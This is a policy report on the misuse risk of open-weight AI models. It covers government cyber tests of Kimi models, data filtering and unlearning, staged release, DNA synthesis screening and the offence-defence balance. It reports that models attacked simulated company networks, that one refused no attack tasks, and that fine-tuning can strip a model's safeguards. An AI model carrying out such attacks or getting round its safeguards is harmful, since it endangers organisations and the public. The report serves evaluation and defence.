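The lag between closed and open-weight models shortened in months, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed, because closed models were improving faster. At AISI's earlier eight-month doubling time for task length, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. At its later doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. These figures are rough because they assume smooth growth. For defenders, the lag in months matters more, because patching software takes as long as it did before.

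### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading American models achieved it for an average of 20 of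 the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The security company Irregular also found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but in its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved none of the hardest set of challenges.

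This gap did not last. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

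On the first of these, a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed Zero Energy, which OpenAI's newest models had solved. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the tests are good evidence that the two have similar hacking ability.

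Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or get around any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42. As in most of AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

### What the lag is good for

The lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Its members had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, about seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared.

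Defenders can't use all of that time for repairs. Suppose the lag is five months, and an organisation needs one month to get access to the closed model and two more to find the flaws that matter. That leaves two months to write patches and install them everywhere. Organisations without early access have to rely on other people's patches.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with the same hacking ability by some point between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. In July, AISI warned that it could not tell from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in the spring, but one had done so by December. Open-weight models could take longer to match a future jump, or a developer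 could publish the weights of a frontier model immediately, leaving no lag.

### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is low if people could already get the same help elsewhere:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
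3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of threats such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. A study that shows a model giving accurate facts about a pathogen, for example, has not shown marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. An incomplete analysis can still be right about the danger.

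They judged the marginal risk from digitally altered sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models made such images much easier to produce, small models could run on a laptop, and victims had already suffered. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Applying the same steps to Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a more worrying result.

| Step | Software flaws, early 2024 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and attacks on company networks, late 2026 |
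|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | A small criminal gang has the model attack a company |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Attackers also have closed models, stolen API keys and other open-weight models |
| Existing defences | Layers of security and rewards for reporting flaws | The same, plus safeguards on closed models |
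| Evidence of added risk | No known malicious success with open models | Matches Mythos 5 in simulations, refuses nothing, costs about $42 per success |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Still true, but many organisations patch slowly |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically | Simulations predict something about real networks, and attackers can run or rent the model |

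How much a new open-weight model adds to the risk depends heavily on which model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to add little compared with DeepSeek's model, but it adds a great deal compared with Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% and was among the best open-weight models in July. It also offers similar ability to Mythos 5, a closed model, without monitoring or bans, though that comparison should include the chance of getting around Mythos 5's safeguards.

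A developer can make almost any release look harmless by comparing it with the most recent one. But if ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, the total risk becomes 2.6 times as high. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

The low 2024 estimate for hacking no longer holds, though it was reasonable at the time. It relied partly on a lack of evidence that attackers could use open-weight models successfully, and models were far weaker then. Its assumption about better tools for defenders is still partly true, because closed models remain ahead. In biology, the main uncertainty is still whether a model's help with planning leads to success in the laboratory.

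Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the six steps to be enough to decide whether to publish a model. The steps do not include weighing benefits against risks, and they cannot cover a threat nobody has thought of.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that stay in place after a model is published. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats from training text, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), which was more than ten times better than existing defences added after training. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models at unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues, reviewing recent studies, also consider filtering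 one of the most durable defences available.

Users can still supply the information that was filtered out of the training data, and filtering may work less well on much larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer of a very large model may remove the obviously dangerous documents and still leave enough for the model to infer the rest.

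Moonshot's filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much harder this is for hacking. According to Moonshot's account, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its practice exercises, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

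Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

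Two things probably explain this modest effect. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove all of that skill without making the model worse at programming. The cuts also came too late to remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of that model, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains.

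Moonshot used its own test, which outsiders cannot check. The test also seems easier than ExploitBench, since Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The comparison with and without the cuts is still valuable because developers rarely publish such comparisons. In later tests, AISI confirmed that a great deal of hacking ability remained.

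### Can training make safeguards permanent?

Some researchers try to train a model so that removing its safeguards would take nearly as much work as training it again. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Neither approach is reliable yet. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that other researchers have undone leading methods with very little further training.

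Some tests have also made these defences look stronger than they were. A defence may withstand the attacks its inventors tried but fail against the next one. The developer of a closed model can then add another defence, but a published model has to withstand every later technique with the safeguards it already has.

Someone who trains a model on harmless examples, perhaps so it can answer customers' questions, may also weaken its refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues cite research finding that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed, so a developer that relies on refusals stands to lose more protection as its models get larger.

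### Testing for the worst case

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release. For an open-weight model, this shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it. Tse and colleagues want developers to let specialists modify the model before release, as an attacker might, and measure what it can then do in biology and hacking. Developers should compare the results with those of other open-weight and closed models, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3.

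Worst-case testing is useful mainly because it can lead a developer to cancel a release. It can't prove that a release is safe, because testers have only weeks, while attackers will have years, better techniques and new software to connect to the model. A developer should therefore leave a margin and withhold the model even if its test results fall just short of the level it considers unacceptable.

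Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model if its risk stays acceptable even after someone has modified it. A yellow model requires a restricted or gradual release, and a red one should stay unpublished. Developers of closed models can manage yellow risks by checking customers and filtering answers, but neither measure works once anyone can download the model. The framework is less strict than it could be because it has no fixed limits for each zone. A model's zone depends on an overall judgement that includes how well society can cope with attacks, which gives developers a lot of leeway to justify publishing.

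### Delayed and partial release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company let selected security partners examine the model first, then broadened access, and published the weights last.

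Two weeks is enough time to discover a serious problem, but far too little for most organisations to fix the flaws such a model can find. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' strongest hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but AISI's December results are consistent with his concern.

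A developer could also offer a model only through its own service, or give the weights only to approved researchers. Either approach preserves much of the benefit for science, but not the independence that other users want. Both require good security against leaks.

Moonshot follows a looser rule. It does not want open-weight models to be better at hacking than the best existing models, and says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This leaves some time to prepare. But the rule sets no upper limit on danger, because the level it allows rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. Restraint by one company also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model, as DeepSeek apparently already had.

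### Companies that host models

Because the largest models need expensive servers, many people will use them through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosts know which models their customers are running, so developers could work with them to monitor use. A government could require hosts to identify customers, watch for attacks and refuse to offer versions with their safeguards removed.

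A developer can already impose conditions on companies that host its model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires companies that offer the model as a service and earn over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. The known conditions are commercial, but a similar agreement could require hosts to monitor for misuse. This would work on companies that have something to lose, but it would have little effect on a criminal host.

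Hosting duties would stop a harmful person who has little money and no servers, but not a well-funded gang, and they will protect less as smaller models catch up with today's largest ones. The websites that distribute weights can also remove models that somebody has altered for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues consider this feasible for models made to produce sexual images of real people. Copies would still circulate privately, but fewer people would find them.

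### What do the rules require?

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary review of models before release. The White House's framework covers hacking risks from certain closed frontier models but, according to The Next Web, does not cover open-weight models so far. A check before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, can still test them, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and that users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

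The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, but not general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. In principle, this covers the models of most concern, but a regulator may need the cooperation of a developer in another country, and a penalty after publication would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

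China matters most here because its companies develop the leading open-weight models. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. TC260, a national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

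Much therefore depends on what Chinese companies choose to do. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but two months later it delayed GLM-5.3, and in November it helped write the framework with Concordia AI. This shows that a company can change its practice quickly without a law. It could reverse the change just as quickly if it began losing customers because of a delay.

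## Which protections work whatever model an attacker uses?

A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got help from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, no model can exploit that flaw. Measures like these build society's resilience, its ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. They don't depend on AI developers, but they need work from thousands of other organisations. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by a few months, and much of this work takes longer than that.

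### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes AI harm as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the attempt succeeds, and the success leads to wider damage. Safeguards and limits on release act on development and spread. Bernardi and colleagues want more effort to go into adaptation, their term for reducing the harm from capabilities that people already have.

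One example is terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments can make an attempt less likely by working together to trace and prosecute attackers. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws before the terrorists find them. Fewer people will die in a successful attack if hospitals have backup power and cities have rehearsed restarting the grid.

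Controls on models get harder to enforce because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. To maintain these controls, governments would have to oversee smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps private citizens.

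Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that a government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level soon takes far less computing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of soil.

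Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, and wants governments to use that time to build defences. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models. Better forecasts also help, because they let defenders start work before the capability exists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this neglect to politics, because a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree, whereas resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. They also think restrictions are brittle,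 since a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them.

### Can society adapt in time?

Some harms are too large to repair afterwards. A bank can reimburse its customers after a theft, but no one can reverse the deaths in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage may be permanent if a threat goes unchecked even briefly, and that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became widely understood. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes published models much better at hacking.

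American rules on DNA orders show how long even a popular defence can take to put in place. In May 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to revise or replace their existing rules. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. The whole process will have taken 29 months, despite support from both parties and much of the industry. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, they could catch up with the closed models of the day at least four times in that period.

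Delaying the spread of a capability is most useful where defences take longest to build, so strict safeguards on biological help make sense even if one expects them to fail eventually. If a capability will spread anyway, a late defence is still better than none. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models made no clear difference to beginners, so there may have been more time than Toner thought, though the trial did not cover later models.

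### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks the customer's identity and asks about the purpose of a worrying order before deciding whether to fill it. A chatbot can explain how to make a virus but cannot supply the DNA, so screening can stop an attack even after every safeguard on the model has failed.

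*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid synthesis screening to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed how the technology could be misused. In the following years, companies developed screening software for voluntary use. In April 2024, a federal framework tied screening to research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

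The new policy adds outside checks and penalties, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in a laboratory. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

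The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. Suppliers don't have to screen orders from private companies or individuals, and a supplier that skips screening saves money. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress's approval.

Two bills would extend the duty to the whole American market. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January. It went to the commerce committee, and the House has its own version. The Senate bill would require every provider that sells to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Neither bill was law when NTI wrote about them in mid-November, and both will lapse unless they are enacted before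 the present Congress ends in January 2027.

Some of the companies whose products raised the concern support mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would help responsible manufacturers, which now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening. It would cost AI companies very little, so their support is weaker evidence that they will sacrifice their own interests than delaying a release would be.

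In a Chinese report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), three American biosecurity experts describe further weaknesses in the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers can choose to buy back. She adds that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous organism. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT nevertheless welcomes the policy because it makes misuse harder, and hopes companies will extend screening to all their customers.

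American rules do not bind suppliers that sell only abroad. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain and New Zealand. It also suggests that making screening a condition of selling to Americans could spread the practice without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want American customers.

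Good screening also has to recognise dangerous orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If companies only just met both targets and each dangerous order went to one chosen at random, about 72% of those orders would reach a company that recognised the danger. Google DeepMind's trial watermark for AI-designed proteins, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, could give DNA companies another way to check a design, but only if the tool that produced the design uses the watermark.

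Screening would not have kept a pathogen from Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, because he already had access to one. Other defences therefore have to work after an attack has begun.

### Slowing an outbreak

The damage from a contagious pathogen depends on how far it spreads before people respond. If one person has it at first and total infections double every five days, about a million people will have caught it after 100 days. If the total doubles every ten days instead, about a thousand people will have caught it by then.

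Early detection lets health services act while an outbreak is small. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar or fast-growing genetic sequences in wastewater and in samples from patients, and may notice an outbreak before doctors recognise a pattern of illness. If an outbreak doubles in size every five days, it is 64 times smaller when detected 30 days sooner. An early warning is useful only if someone is ready to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

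Masks and cleaner indoor air slow the spread of airborne diseases. A well-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, whatever pathogen they carry. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room, which protects people even if they do nothing themselves. Several partial defences can together stop a disease that none of them could stop alone. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks prevent 40% of those infections and cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, the number falls to 1.08. Another measure that prevented a tenth of the remaining infections would bring it to 0.97, and the outbreak would begin to shrink.

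These measures partly answer Sotos's objection that a defence against one pathogen often does nothing against the next. Masks and clean air work even before anyone has identified the disease, if it spreads through the air. But factories can't produce billions of respirators in a week, and builders can't refit every school during an outbreak, so governments and building owners have to pay in advance for an event that may never happen.

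Most vaccines have to match the pathogen. Britain authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A disease that kept doubling every five days could reach most of the world's population in about half that time. Toner suggests research on vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, as well as factories that can increase production quickly. Masks and clean air would have to hold the disease back until a vaccine was ready.

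The November policy covers only DNA purchases, so it requires none of these measures. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. That is a strong argument for the spending, because it would be worthwhile even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

### Repairing software

A software repair is much easier to distribute than a mask. Once a company has written it, each extra copy costs almost nothing, and most phones and browsers can install it automatically. AI can help find the flaw and write the repair. According to Bernardi and colleagues, American research agencies were already funding a competition to develop such tools in 2024, two years before Project Glasswing.

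Defenders have benefited before from powerful tools that search for software flaws. Fuzzers are programs that feed other software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it fail. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that anyone can download them. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But before defences improved, 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because fuzzers only find flaws, whereas the best AI models can carry out whole attacks in simulations.

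Publicity can also help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that open software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of one can change the code.

But a repair doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. A large technology company may update its machines within hours, but a hospital may have to wait until the maker of a scanner approves the change, and a small town may have nobody whose job is to install updates. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They propose giving these organisations AI-assisted security tests and extending to them programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, but someone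 would still have to fix what the tests found.

### When repairs cause outages

Installing repairs faster can also disrupt services. In November 2026, failures disrupted services at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that organisations rushing to patch flaws found by AI can introduce new glitches. The government saw no sign that attackers had caused the latest outages or that the outages were linked.

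AI plausibly played a part in some of the outages, but not all of them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that banks and the NSA reportedly linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. Microsoft said AI did not cause its own failure. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

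Installing more repairs raises the risk of an outage, even if each repair is fairly safe. If an organisation installs 50 a month and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, it has a 39% chance of at least one outage that month. If the number rose to 180, in line with the jump in serious flaws that Epoch AI reported for May 2026, the chance would be 84%.

Engineers can reduce this risk by trying a repair on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it, but attackers can use the flaw during testing. An organisation with a good security team can run the tests overnight, while one without has to either install the repair untested or leave the flaw open. AI that tests repairs could therefore be as valuable to defenders as AI that finds more flaws.

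### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. The question is useful for thinking about AI because AI in effect gives both sides many more workers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use, because an invader can go round it, so a country that doubles its spending and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection. When both sides' investments are small, increasing them tends to help the attacker, who can concentrate on the gaps. Once investments are large enough, the defender starts to cover all the gaps, and further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in simple models of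 ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. They don't expect it everywhere, and think missile defence is probably an exception.

A simplified version for software shows how this works. Suppose a program has n flaws, an attacker has a chance a of finding each one, and the defender has a chance d of finding and repairing it. If all these discoveries are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

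1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ.

The table is for a program with ten flaws, assuming both sides have equally good AI, so a and d are equal. In the last column, the target has only an 80% chance of having installed each repair, which lowers d by a fifth.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if the target installs every repair | Attacker's chance if the target installs 80% of repairs |
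|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Better AI helps the attacker at first, because both sides still miss many flaws and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, the defender gains a large advantage, but only if the target installs the repairs. If it doesn't, the attacker remains very likely to succeed however good the defender's AI becomes. The example assumes a fixed number of flaws, although programmers keep writing new software, and leaves out defences that limit the damage after a break-in.

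*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations with weak cyber defences, also cautions that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only if companies invest in defence. An attacker who invests will gain an advantage over a defender who doesn't. The NCSC's November 2026 report of a rise in AI-driven attacks, mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses, is consistent with this.

Closing every gap is harder in biosecurity than in software. A software maker can repair a flaw once for millions of customers, but a vaccine has to reach each person, and clean air has to reach each building. A contagious disease also spreads from places with weak defences to places with strong ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better model might not always let defenders keep up, because even a very capable model might not easily find a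 cure for a biological agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it.

Defenders against biological attacks have one advantage, which is that an attacker has to obtain materials and do difficult physical work. Each failed attempt takes time and may attract attention, whereas a hacker can try thousands of targets with little effort. DNA screening relies on the attacker's need for materials. If automated laboratories reduce the physical work, defenders will lose some of their advantage.

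The balance also depends on what people measure. If attacks became more common but less damaging, one person might say that AI had helped attackers and another that it had helped defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore argues that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the aim is to strengthen defence in either case. That is right for choosing between particular measures, but someone deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous biological abilities needs to know whether defenders could keep up.

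### Police, tip-offs and deterrence

Police can stop an attack without knowing which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. They may get a tip from a flatmate who notices strange equipment, or from a member of a group who has second thoughts. Under the November policy, verified screeners will also report flagged DNA orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. These reports could give police a lead while a plot is still being prepared, even if the attacker planned it on a private computer.

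A tip-off helps only if someone follows it up in time. Japanese police received complaints about Aum Shinrikyo but did not act on them soon enough. More reports could make timely follow-up harder, since most suspicious orders will have innocent explanations and investigators have limited time.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens attackers with penalties, from deterrence by denial, which makes attacks hard to carry out. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each is likely to work against the motives discussed earlier.

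| Motive | Threat of punishment | Making attacks fail | Where tip-offs may come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Strong if arrest is likely, weak if the criminal is safe abroad | Strong, because a failed attack earns nothing | Rivals, accomplices and banks |
| Revenge | Uncertain, especially if the attacker is reckless | May lead to a simpler weapon | Family, colleagues and the intended victim |
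| Coercion | Fairly strong, because making demands creates evidence | Strong, because the threat loses its force | The people who receive the threat |
| Political ideology | Weak for people ready to die, stronger for leaders | Encourages groups to keep using familiar weapons | Informers and former members |
| The end of the world | Very weak | May divert the attacker without changing the aim | Recruits, neighbours and suppliers |
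| Notoriety | Weak if the attacker expects to die | Moderate, because failure brings less fame | People who hear the attacker boast |

Punishment requires attribution, which means finding out who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats better attribution as a deterrent to biological attacks. DNA synthesis records can help with attribution, and the June open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, argues that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". Traceability is likely to deter someone who wants to avoid being caught, such as an extortionist or a scientist with a career to protect, but unlikely to deter someone who plans to die or wants the world to know who did it.

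Denial can reduce harm even when it does not discourage an attacker. When Aum's biological weapons failed, the cult turned to sarin, which killed far fewer people than a contagious pathogen could have. If DNA screening leads a would-be bioterrorist to build a bomb instead, the police still have an attack to prevent, but a bomb cannot spread from person to person.

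## Do measures against misuse put too much power in few hands?

Some measures against misuse do put too much power in few hands. If only a few companies and governments can use the most powerful AI, fewer people can attack with it, but those companies and governments gain an advantage over everyone else. The danger is small when a measure blocks one ability, such as help with making pathogens, and much larger when it limits who can use powerful AI at all or requires watching everyone.

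Suppose ten organisations hold a model that could help its owner take over a country, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of having a leader who tries and succeeds. The chance of a takeover is then about 2% in one year and 18% over ten years. These figures are invented, but they show that a short list of users is safe only if the people on it are extremely trustworthy or something restrains them. Rivalry among the ten may provide some restraint, but it would be absent if only one organisation held the model.

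### Which mistake is harder to undo?

The best argument for restriction is that governments can lift it later. A developer can still publish a withheld model if it turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Courts and inspectors can also watch a few large developers, but not everyone who has downloaded a model.

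Defenders of openness can reply that power is hard to take back too. A group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to monitor opponents, sway voters and keep its advantage. Restrictions can therefore be reversed only while people outside the group can still force a change, and secrecy makes that harder. Bostrom notes that opponents of a secret research ban might call a government that justifies harsh measures with secret information "dangerously unaccountable to its citizens". They might add that openness lets more people work on defences.

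Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that publishing a model's weights gives more people a chance to misuse it, but also helps independent researchers study safety. They warn that keeping powerful AI in few hands risks a massive concentration of power. They leave open whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the added risk of misuse.

Open weights are a limited check on power, because running a model takes computers. A journalist can run one copy of a downloaded model, while a government with large data centres, including a repressive one, can run a million. Openness protects people quite well against a supplier that cuts them off or censors the model's answers, but much less well against an opponent with a thousand times their computing power.

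The argument from irreversibility is strongest for abilities that could kill millions and have few ordinary uses. People need general abilities such as reasoning, writing and programming to compete with a powerful institution or hold it to account, so the argument for openness is strongest for those.

### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

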